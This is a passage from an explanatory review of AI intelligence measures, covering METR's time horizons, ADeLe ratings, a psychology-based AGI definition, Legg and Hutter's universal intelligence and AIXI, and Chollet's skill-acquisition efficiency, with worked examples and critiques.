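Here *p* is the system's probability of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes, and *α* and *β* are numbers fitted to its results. When *p* is 50 per cent, the left side is zero, so log₂(*t*) = *α* / *β*. If *α* is 4.2 and *β* is 0.6, log₂(*t*) is 7 and the horizon is 128 minutes.

METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at that level, so the left side is 1.39 and the same system's horizon is only 26 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out this gap in METR's results. The shorter horizon is more relevant for work where failures have serious consequences.

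METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, regardless of how long the AI takes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against misreading it as the time a system can work unattended. A system with a two-hour horizon might finish or fail a two-hour task in five minutes.

Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a more recent doubling time of roughly four months and a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That horizon is the latest within the range METR considers reliable. METR reported only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable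 with its current tasks.

Evaluators can locate the 50 per cent point well only if they have enough tasks on both sides of it. When a system solves most of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on how the evaluators assume the curve continues. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Four attempts at a 40-hour task could take 160 hours, and some of the engineers would fail. METR already lacked valid timings for 29 per cent of the tasks in the present set and used an expert's estimate instead.

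Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore do not always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

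The ADeLe Team considers METR's time horizon much the same as its own volume scale, and argues that one dimension explains and predicts less than many. An advantage of METR's measure is that its times mostly come from people who did the work, whereas a language model estimated ADeLe's volume ratings. Hours are also easier to understand than a profile of 18 numbers. But a horizon for software tasks is little guide to other kinds of work, and METR's original set included only tasks that a program could score.

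### A definition of AGI from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than 30 co-authors, takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory from more than a century of factor analysis of human test results, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. The theory has three layers, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom.

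One standard version has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and his co-authors left out the six physical or sensory ones, which include smell and touch, and built ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
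| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The points come from narrower abilities. Retrieval, for example, has 6 points for fluency, of which both models got 4, and 4 points for not inventing facts, of which both got 0. Unlike ADeLe and METR's method, the definition has no scale of demand and no curve. It describes tasks that anyone can test a system on by hand, with no fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two testers may reach different totals.

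In August 2026, the definition's official website still listed total scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the score of 57 provides little information about the leading models of late 2026.

### Demand ratings made by a language model

In the ADeLe study, GPT-4o rated the questions, helped remove faulty ones and helped grade the answers, and it was also one of the 15 models tested. The researchers discarded about 12 per cent of the remaining questions because GPT-4o and a second grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's own answer was right. This selection may have helped make GPT-4o the most predictable of the 15 models.

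To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two raters who always differed by exactly one level on a six-level scale would still score 0.83.

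The levels also don't always follow the researchers' rule of thumb. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a well-known puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds. Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. Most five-year-olds know the answer, but under the rule only about one person in 1,000 should be able to solve a level 4 task. The researchers describe their scales as absolute, and a model's measured ability doesn't depend on which other models they test. But the rule defines the levels by how many people could solve a task, and nobody gave the questions to large samples of people to find out.

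Zhou and colleagues reply that there are no true levels to compare the ratings with, and that human raters are not a gold standard either. Some of their raters misread terms, got tired or lacked the necessary knowledge. Their better evidence is that the ratings helped predict success on benchmarks the predictor had never seen, which random or meaningless ratings could not have done. The ratings therefore contain useful information about difficulty, but a scale can predict well even if its name is wrong or its steps are uneven.

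### Human categories and chosen weights

The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how people differ from one another, and machines may differ along other lines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that standardising a test does not establish measurement invariance in machines, so the doubt about giving IQ tests to models applies here too. Zhou and colleagues think that reasoning and comprehension are meaningful categories for AI but that working memory and processing speed are not very informative. Those two abilities make up a fifth of the AGI score.

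Finding the categories by factor analysis of AI results would miss any ability that nearly all the models of one generation have, or nearly all lack, because it would not explain any differences between them. The ADeLe Team therefore prefers to define abilities in advance, and says the initial list matters little if researchers then test which abilities predict results. For the OECD's capability scales, experts assign levels to AI systems directly, which the ADeLe Team considers simpler but less robust.

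Another dispute is about which parts of a system should count. Hendrycks and his co-authors switched off external tools when testing long-term memory. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another, and say that this creates a brittle illusion of general ability. The essay *a bad definition of agi* objects that they have no clear rule for identifying contortions. They count looking up a saved note as one, but not writing out a chain of reasoning, although that arguably uses skill in writing to make up for weak logic. Switching tools off is reasonable for finding out what the model itself retains, but the result is a poor guide to what a product with saved notes can do.

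Hendrycks and his co-authors also chose to weight the domains equally to give priority to breadth. These weights affect the score less than the list of domains does. GPT-5 would score 40 without general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 72 if those three counted triple. The standard theory treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability. If the definition did the same and weighted the resulting nine domains equally, GPT-5 would score 61.

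*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory to measure generality but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system without a body could score at most 50 per cent. A simple average lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, so *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative. The choice of average can greatly change the result. For example, a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero overall because both scored zero for memory storage.

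ADeLe avoids this problem by leaving its 18 abilities separate. Anyone who wants to rank systems with it still has to decide which abilities matter most. For a particular job, they can base that decision on what the job demands, but there is no such guide for intelligence in general.

### What a profile says about learning

ADeLe's "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction" scale rates how much a question requires new concepts or analogies. But the system answers each question once and gets no feedback, so the results don't show whether it improves. A high score could come from working out an unfamiliar idea or from having trained on many similar questions. GPT-4o, which rated how unusual each question was, had no access to the models' training data. The "unseen" benchmarks were new only to the predictor. All of them were public by the end of 2024, so some of the 15 models may have trained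 on them.

METR's tasks allow more learning, because a system can try something, see an error and change its approach. Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the growth in time horizons to systems adapting better to their mistakes. But the time horizon depends only on whether the system succeeds in the end, so a system that already knew the solution gets the same credit as one that discovered it during the task.

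The AGI definition tests learning more directly. It gives 10 points for storing new information from recent experience, such as a conversation the day before. It gives one more point, under on-the-spot reasoning, for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-4 and GPT-5 got none of these 11 points. But a system could still score 89 out of 100 without being able to do either.

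## Intelligence averaged over all environments, and rank among all programs

Hendrycks and his co-authors had to decide which ten domains make up general intelligence and how much weight to give each. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid such decisions. Their measure, universal intelligence, averages an agent's performance over every environment a computer can simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. The definition requires an exact meaning for "simpler", but no human sample, list of abilities or rival systems.

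### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has very low complexity, because a program can print it with a short loop. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 1,048,576 binary strings of 20 digits but only 1,023 programs shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program less than half its own length.

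The length of a program depends on the language, which theorists call the reference machine. By the invariance theorem, if a 500-bit translator lets language B run any program written for language A, no object's complexity in B can exceed its complexity in A by more than 500 bits. That difference is negligible for a string of a trillion digits but large for a short one.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will ever finish.

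### Legg and Hutter's formula

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. Always guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but an agent that keeps count of the results can do better if they are biased. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out from the rewards what it should do.

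If the exchange never ends, the total reward could be infinite, and the evaluator has to decide how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly settles into earning 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. Researchers often discount later rewards by a fixed factor per cycle, but that factor determines how far ahead an agent should plan. A factor of 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 cycles, which is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so how much early and late rewards count depends on the environment.

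There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also rely on this principle. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same first four numbers and then 58. Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity *K* has a weight of 2^(−*K*). This is also the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit.

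The universal intelligence of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The sum covers every computable environment *μ* with bounded reward. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in it. The weights depend on complexity, not difficulty. For example, an environment that gives the agent complicated observations but full reward for any action is complex but very easy.

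Here is the calculation for two invented agents in three environments. The specialist uses a built-in program to play excellent chess, and otherwise presses buttons at random. The learner knows nothing at first, but tries actions and repeats patterns that have brought rewards. The complexities are unrealistically small to keep the numbers readable.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
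|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A button pays only if the agent pressed the other one last | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 0 |

The specialist scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/32 + 1/256 = 0.082, and the learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.6/32 = 0.131. On an unweighted average, the specialist would lead by 0.67 to 0.50. A real chess environment would need a far longer program and so would get almost no weight, which is why Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to have a very low universal intelligence.

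### Learning, built-in knowledge and AIXI

The two button environments look identical at first. An agent that always presses the same button earns nothing in the second, and one that always alternates wastes half its presses in the first. The agent isn't told which environment it is in, so to do well in both it has to find out from the rewards. The faster it does so, the more reward it collects, so quick learners score higher even though learning speed isn't part of the measure's definition.

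However, the score does not depend on whether an agent's success comes from built-in skill or from learning. Suppose an engineer combines the two agents, so that the new one uses the built-in program for chess and learns everything else. It scores 0.135, the same as an agent that taught itself chess quickly enough to earn the same rewards.

In principle, an agent that learns nothing can get almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. If rewards after the first 1,000 cycles make up less than 1 per cent of the total, a table listing the best agent's response to every possible history of up to 1,000 cycles would score within 0.01 of that agent. The table would be far too large to build. Legg and Hutter accept such cases because they want to measure how well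 an agent performs, regardless of how it works.

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined in 2000. It considers every computable environment consistent with what has happened so far, weights each by 2^(−*K*), and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across them all. It scores highest because universal intelligence is in effect the reward an agent can expect in an environment drawn at random with these weights, and AIXI is defined to maximise that expectation. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI's top score does not independently confirm that the measure is right.

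AIXI cannot be computed, and being best on average doesn't make it best in any particular environment. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. A system built for driving starts with a lot of knowledge about roads, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### Dependence on the reference machine

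If the evaluator switches to a programming language with a built-in instruction for chess, the complexity of chess falls to 1 bit, and that of the two button environments rises to 4 and 6 bits. The specialist now scores 0.539 and the learner 0.066. No complexity changes by more than 7 bits, but a 7-bit change alters a weight by a factor of 128.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem in 2007. They expected little difference between one simple machine and another, at least for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter later proved that nothing guarantees this. In their version, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the weights may come from any universal prior, which must give every environment in the class some positive weight. For any margin ε above zero, however small, they proved three results:

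- Whatever prior defines the score, there is another prior such that an AIXI built on it scores within ε of the lowest possible score.
- For any AIXI, there is a prior under which it scores at most ε while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable agent, there is a prior under which it scores within ε of the highest possible score.

The last result applies even to an agent that does nothing. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

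The proof of the second result uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. This environment has a weight of 0.99, and all the others share the remaining 0.01. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

The first result relies on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. Under this prior, AIXI assigns a high probability to getting zero reward forever if it departs from some fixed routine. AIXI therefore keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than a very small reward from it, and never discovers that departing would not end its rewards. If the routine predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI gets a third of the digits right, fewer than it would by guessing.

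This problem does not arise in pure prediction, where the predictor sees the correct digit whatever it guessed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, explains that changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors in prediction, but that no such invariance theorem is possible for AIXI. One proposed fix is to allow only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine, but Leike objects that the standard machine must still be chosen. A dogmatic machine can also easily meet this requirement in one direction. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that keeps AIXI to its routine whenever AIXI expects more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward can run the original machine's programs with at most 7 extra bits.

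*Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* gives another contrived example. With a very carefully chosen machine, the contributions of all environments but one cancel out for certain agents. The remaining environment forbids one action. An agent that takes this action on 1 per cent of turns does no better than one that takes it on 99 per cent, because over infinitely many turns both are certain to take it eventually.

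These machines are artificial, and two ordinary programming languages might still rank sensible agents similarly. But the formula is incomplete until someone picks a machine, and nobody has found a principled way to pick one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but proved that no stable set of weights exists.

### Practical tests

One objection to Legg and Hutter's measure is that it cannot be computed. They respond by distinguishing the definition of intelligence from a test for it. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, although they can only check for a limited number of them. Similarly, an evaluator could estimate universal intelligence from a sample of environments.

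Hernández-Orallo had already built a test based on related ideas in the late 1990s. His C-test asks people or machines to complete sequences such as a, d, g, j, which continues with m and has a complexity of 9. He measured complexity with a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity, devised by Leonid Levin, that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Legg and Hutter considered the results for people reasonable, but objected that the test only requires prediction, so the test-taker never has to explore. The test also takes a lot of computation to prepare, since finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program took more than 2 trillion program runs.

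Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided that problem by choosing environments at random. Each environment is a program, and each additional bit of length halves the chance of choosing it. Short programs are therefore chosen more often, and the evaluator can simply average the results. Legg and Veness called the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine was BF, a language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces a random symbol. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100. They ran each environment twice, the second time with the signs of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

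In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents finished in the order Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest. Next came an agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations, then three versions of Q-learning, which keeps a table of the future reward it expects from each action in each situation. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest. It did less well against the other agents in shorter runs because it learns slowly, so an agent's rank on this test depends on how much experience it gets. MC-AIXI's score rose steadily with the amount of planning it did before each action.

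Changing the number of symbols on BF's tape to 2, 10 or 20 gave similar results, as did reversing the order of rewards and observations. This is some evidence that small changes to a natural machine have little effect on the results, but all these versions are similar to each other. Legg and Veness describe their work as a single data point. The expected ranking supports the measure only modestly, since any reasonable test of learning from rewards might produce it.

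In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test, intended for any person, animal or machine, however slow or fast. The evaluator can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. To make this possible, the test adjusts the complexity of the environments and the time allowed based on how well the candidate is doing.

In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used a simplified version to compare people with Q-learning, a simple table-based algorithm. Each environment had three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and the rewards moved along a fixed random path. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than the algorithm, and suspect that the random patterns favoured it. They also note that the test differs greatly from universal intelligence because its environments do not come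 from a general-purpose programming language.

Q-learning of this kind cannot hold a conversation or plan a journey, so the result is poor evidence that it is as intelligent as a person, and better evidence that such a test should not be used alone to compare the two. Random states and rewards give people little chance to use what they know about objects, space or other people, and much of their advantage over simple algorithms may come from that knowledge.

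### Simple environments and human tasks

The weights of infinitely many environments can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero, so including complex environments in the average cannot make them important. A finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of any agent's score. An agent that is very good at medicine but slow to notice a simple pattern, such as alternating buttons, could therefore rank below one with the opposite strengths.

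The sampled environments were less trivial than this suggests. Almost 40 per cent of the programs in Legg and Veness's sample had 10 symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Programs with fewer than 5 symbols did not produce interesting environments, while many with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to the researchers. Even an incomprehensible environment, however, may not resemble anything that people need to do.

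Chollet objects to non-human scales more generally. He argues that all known intelligence is specialised, including human intelligence. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but do worse than a simple rule at finding the longest one. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that a test should use tasks within the human range and compare systems that start with similar prior knowledge, and he built his own measure on that basis.

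Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights for all problems, which their measure does not use. This answers the mathematical point, but the weights then determine which agents count as intelligent. Those weights depend on how briefly a programming language can describe an environment, not on how much the environment matters to anyone. Legg and Veness concede part of this when they suggest that a more complex reference machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that common real-world challenges would also be common in the test. The evaluator would then be choosing which tasks are relevant.

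A non-human scale has the advantage that it can cover agents with unfamiliar senses and goals. Legg and Hutter point to tests of animals, where human habits can mislead the tester. Rats, for instance, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through other senses. This is a good reason to compare very different kinds of agent on such a scale, but a weak one for using it to decide whether a system can do human work.

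### Rank among all possible outcomes and programs

Comparing an agent with every possible program is another way to avoid choosing a comparison group of humans or machines. The idea builds on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Optimisation power is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. If an agent achieves the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, its optimisation power is 10 bits. If four of these outcomes tie for best and the agent achieves one of them, its optimisation power is 8 bits.

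Yudkowsky did not equate this number with intelligence, which he called "efficient cross-domain optimization". One reader pointed out that a rich person can also bring about unlikely outcomes. Another objected that the number ignores how many attempts the agent made. Someone who tries a million random outcomes and keeps the best will typically reach about 20 bits without any cleverness. Yudkowsky also distinguished Deep Blue, which has to find good moves in every game, from its programmers, who did their work only once.

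Yudkowsky suggested that one could rate plans in the same way, by comparing a plan's expected value with that of all possible plans. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher whose wider programme is the subject of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), applies the idea to policies, which are complete rules for choosing actions. For a given goal and set of beliefs about the environment, the intelligence of a policy *π* is

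*g*(*π*) = −log₂ Pr(*U*(*π*′) ≥ *U*(*π*))

*U* is the expected value of a policy for that goal, and *π*′ is a policy drawn at random. The agent has 10 bits of intelligence if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, and 20 bits if about one in a million does.

This norm-referenced score compares an agent with all possible programs. It contains the same information as a percentile, but it still separates agents near the top. Ten bits corresponds to the 99.9th percentile and 20 bits to the 99.9999th. An evaluator could confirm a score of 10 bits by testing several thousand random policies. Confirming 100 bits would take more than 10³⁰ tests, so for strong agents the measure is a definition and not a practical test.

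### What counts as a random program

Drawing a policy at random requires specifying how likely each policy is. Suppose the task is to press left or right ten times, and each right press earns a point. There are 1,024 possible sequences, so if all are equally likely, an agent that always presses right has an intelligence of 10 bits. If short programs are more likely, "always press right" is one of the most common policies. If its program is 3 bits long, it is drawn at least one time in eight, so the agent scores at most 3 bits.

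Now suppose the task gives points for an irregular sequence whose shortest program takes 12 bits. An agent that produces it still scores 10 bits if all sequences are equally likely, but could score up to 12 if shorter programs are more likely. For any single task, the choice of prior cannot rank a worse agent above a better one, because every policy that matches the better agent also beats the worse one. But the prior does change the number of bits, so it can change which of two achievements on different tasks looks more impressive.

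If changing the programming language changes every policy's probability by a factor of at most 2^*c*, it changes the score by at most *c* bits, provided the task stays the same. Universal intelligence has no comparable guarantee. But if the task is to do well on average over all computable environments, Leike and Hutter's problem applies to this score too.

Favouring short programs limits the scores they can get. A policy with a 50-bit program can never score more than 50 bits, however well it performs, because a random draw produces that program with probability at least 2^-50. A short but excellent learning algorithm would therefore score low. One version of Kosoy's measure counts computation as well as length, weighted so that searching through all strings of *n* bits adds about as much to the total as storing *n* bits. A short program that gets its results from a long calculation is then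 unlikely to be drawn, so it can score high.

Kosoy also has to exclude arbitrary goals, since any behaviour is perfect for some goal. A stone, for example, is perfect at lying still. In that version she subtracts the complexity of the goal and of any unusual beliefs about the environment. Producing the irregular sequence then scores zero, because the goal and the behaviour each take 12 bits to describe. Playing chess well scores above zero, because the rules are short but good play takes a long program or a lot of calculation.

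Like Legg and Hutter's formula, none of these versions distinguishes what an agent learned from what its makers built in.

### Environments as voters

The mathematician Samuel Alexander keeps Legg and Hutter's principle that a more intelligent agent should earn higher rewards "in some aggregate sense", but compares agents without giving them numerical scores. He treats the comparison as an election in which each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it.

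Alexander uses an ultrafilter instead of a simple majority, because there are infinitely many environments and because majorities can form cycles, as they can among benchmarks. An ultrafilter is a rule that determines which sets of environments are decisive. For any set, either it or its complement is decisive, but not both. Any set that contains a decisive set is also decisive, and so is the overlap of two decisive sets. This prevents cycles, because if A beats B throughout one decisive set and B beats C throughout another, A beats C throughout the overlap, which is also decisive.

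With a finite number of environments, every such rule makes one of them a dictator, meaning that it alone decides every comparison, in line with Arrow's theorem. A rule over infinitely many environments can avoid this, but then no finite set of environments is decisive, so an agent could earn more than its rival in every environment anyone tests and still be ranked below it. Mathematicians can prove that rules without a dictator exist but cannot construct one explicitly, and different rules can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

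## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

A program that learns chess quickly and a program with chess built in have the same universal intelligence if they earn the same rewards. Chollet designed his 2019 measure to distinguish them. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a scope of tasks. Efficiency depends on the system's prior knowledge, how much information it received while learning and how far it had to generalize beyond its training. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes this definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's, and both definitions rely on Kolmogorov complexity.

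### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that a developer with unlimited data can reach any level of skill with a very crude program. For example, the developer might have endless recordings of a video game, each pairing a situation with a good response. The program stores them in a hash table that groups similar situations together, so it can find a close match without searching every entry. During play, it looks up the stored situation nearest to the current one and copies the response. With enough recordings, the program can play as well as the developer likes using only this lookup.

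If six settings with ten values each describe every situation in a game, a table with a million entries covers them all, while a game with twelve such settings needs a trillion entries. The program is equally crude in both cases, and its score depends on how much data the developer can obtain.

Priors can replace the data. If an engineer who understands the game writes the responses as rules, the program needs no recordings. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) describes skill and intelligence as substitutes when all the conditions are known. Pfister and Jud argue that a system needs intelligence only when some conditions are unknown, or when there are too many known ones to prepare for. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run Chollet's tests, uses the same reasoning in *ARC-AGI Series* to argue against defining AGI as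 a system that can automate most economically valuable work. The foundation accepts such automation as a goal but not as a measure of intelligence.

The argument is strongest for narrow tasks. No lookup table could hold every conversation a customer might start, so a system that handles conversations well must generalise to some extent, though its score does not measure how much.

### Tasks, systems and skill programs

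In Chollet's model, a task presents situations, scores the responses and gives feedback, which may be partial or delayed. For example, chess is a task and a board position is a situation. The intelligent system produces a skill program, which responds to the situations. If the system is an algorithm for training neural networks, the skill program is the trained network.

Each round of training begins with a situation from the task. The system writes a skill program, the program responds, the task returns feedback, and the system updates its own state. The full sequence of situations, responses and feedback is the curriculum. When training ends, the system writes a final skill program, which it can no longer rewrite during the evaluation. The program can still store information as it runs.

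Chollet therefore attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that wrote it. This division is less natural for people, since the same brain learns chess and plays it. Chollet treats the skill program as a conceptual device, a snapshot of what the learner can do at a given moment.

### Generalisation difficulty, priors and experience

The formulas use the Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*), measured in bits, and *K*(*x* | *y*), the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y*. If *y* is almost a copy of *x*, *K*(*x* | *y*) is close to zero. The other symbols are:

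- *S*: the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen skill threshold in the evaluation
- *T*: the shortest skill program that performs optimally on the training situations
- *A*₀: the system before training, and *A*ₜ the system at step *t*
- *D*ₜ: the situation, response and feedback at step *t*

Generalisation difficulty is

GD = *K*(*S* | *T*, *A*₀) / *K*(*S*)

Suppose a system has to pick the larger of two numbers, and the larger one is on the left in every training example. The shortest program that gets all the examples right is "choose left", which helps little in writing a program that compares numbers. If the order is random in the evaluation, GD is close to 1 for a system that knows no arithmetic. If the order was also random in training, and there were many examples, the shortest successful program compares the numbers, and GD is close to 0. Including *A*₀ in the formula makes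 the measure developer-aware, so GD is low in both cases for a system whose engineers gave it arithmetic.

Chollet describes GD as the fraction of the solution's complexity that the training solution explains, but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained. If *S* is 1,000 bits long and someone who has *T* and *A*₀ needs another 300 bits to produce it, the formula gives 0.3, while the fraction explained is 0.7. He must have meant the formula, because he also says a task has zero difficulty if the shortest training solution already works in the evaluation.

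Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system in effect has before training:

P = (*K*(*S*) − *K*(*S* | *A*₀)) / *K*(*S*)

Only relevant knowledge counts. A database of bird species does not raise a system's priors for chess.

Experience adds up what the system receives during training:

E = Σ (*K*(*S* | *A*ₜ) − *K*(*S* | *A*ₜ, *D*ₜ)) / *K*(*S*)

Each term is the number of bits of information about the solution that the newest data add to what the system already has. Random noise adds nothing, and neither do data that repeat what the system remembers. Unlike P, E can exceed 1, because a system may forget something and have to receive it again.

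### The measure and an example

For a given scope of tasks, the measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × GD / (P + E)]

Here *ω* is the value the evaluator places on skill at the task, and *θ* is the skill threshold. The sum covers every curriculum *C* that brings the system up to the threshold, each weighted by its probability *p*(*C*). Another version of the formula replaces the fixed threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

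The next table compares three invented systems that reach the same skill on one task. Value and skill are both 1, and training always succeeds.

| System | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2 |
| Preloaded system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.1 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank all three equally. Chollet's measure ranks the fast learner above the slow one because it needed less information, and above the preloaded system because it started with less of the skill built in. If the fast learner reached the threshold in only 40 per cent of its training runs, its score would fall to 0.2.

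This result depends on generalisation difficulty (GD). *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adopts Chollet's definition but leaves GD out of its description of the formula, which it gives as the speed of skill acquisition divided by experience, knowledge and structural priors. Without GD, the fast learner and the preloaded system would score the same if they acquired the skill at the same speed, since P + E is 1 for both.

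### Can priors and experience add up to less than 1?

For one important kind of learner, they cannot. The following derivation is not Chollet's, although it uses only his definitions.

Take a learner that makes no random choices and finishes training by writing *S* itself. Its state after each step follows entirely from its previous state and the newest data, so the new state cannot contain any information about *S* that those two lacked. At the end the state must contain all of *S*, because the learner can write it out. Each bit of *S* was therefore either in the initial state, where it counts towards P, or in the data, where it counts towards E. Apart from a small constant for each training step,

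P + E = 1 + (information lost during training) / *K*(*S*)

Lost information is any information about *S* that was in the learner's state or its newest data but that the learner failed to keep. In the formula, slow learning counts as lost information, so the fast learner in the table lost none, while the slow learner lost one and a half times the length of the solution.

Having *T* as well as *A*₀ can only make *S* easier to produce, so GD is at most 1 − P. A learner of this kind therefore can't score above 1 − P on a task with value and skill of 1. The preloaded system already has this maximum score, and could improve only by starting with less knowledge.

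The formula also misses some of what people mean by learning quickly. Suppose two systems have perfect memories, and one finds the solution after three examples and the other after a million, although the first three contained enough information to determine it. The remaining examples add nothing to E, so P + E is 1 for both systems, and they get the same score unless the extra examples change *T*. If those examples are varied enough to rule out shortcuts such as "choose left", *T* comes closer to *S*, and the second system's score falls because its GD is lower.

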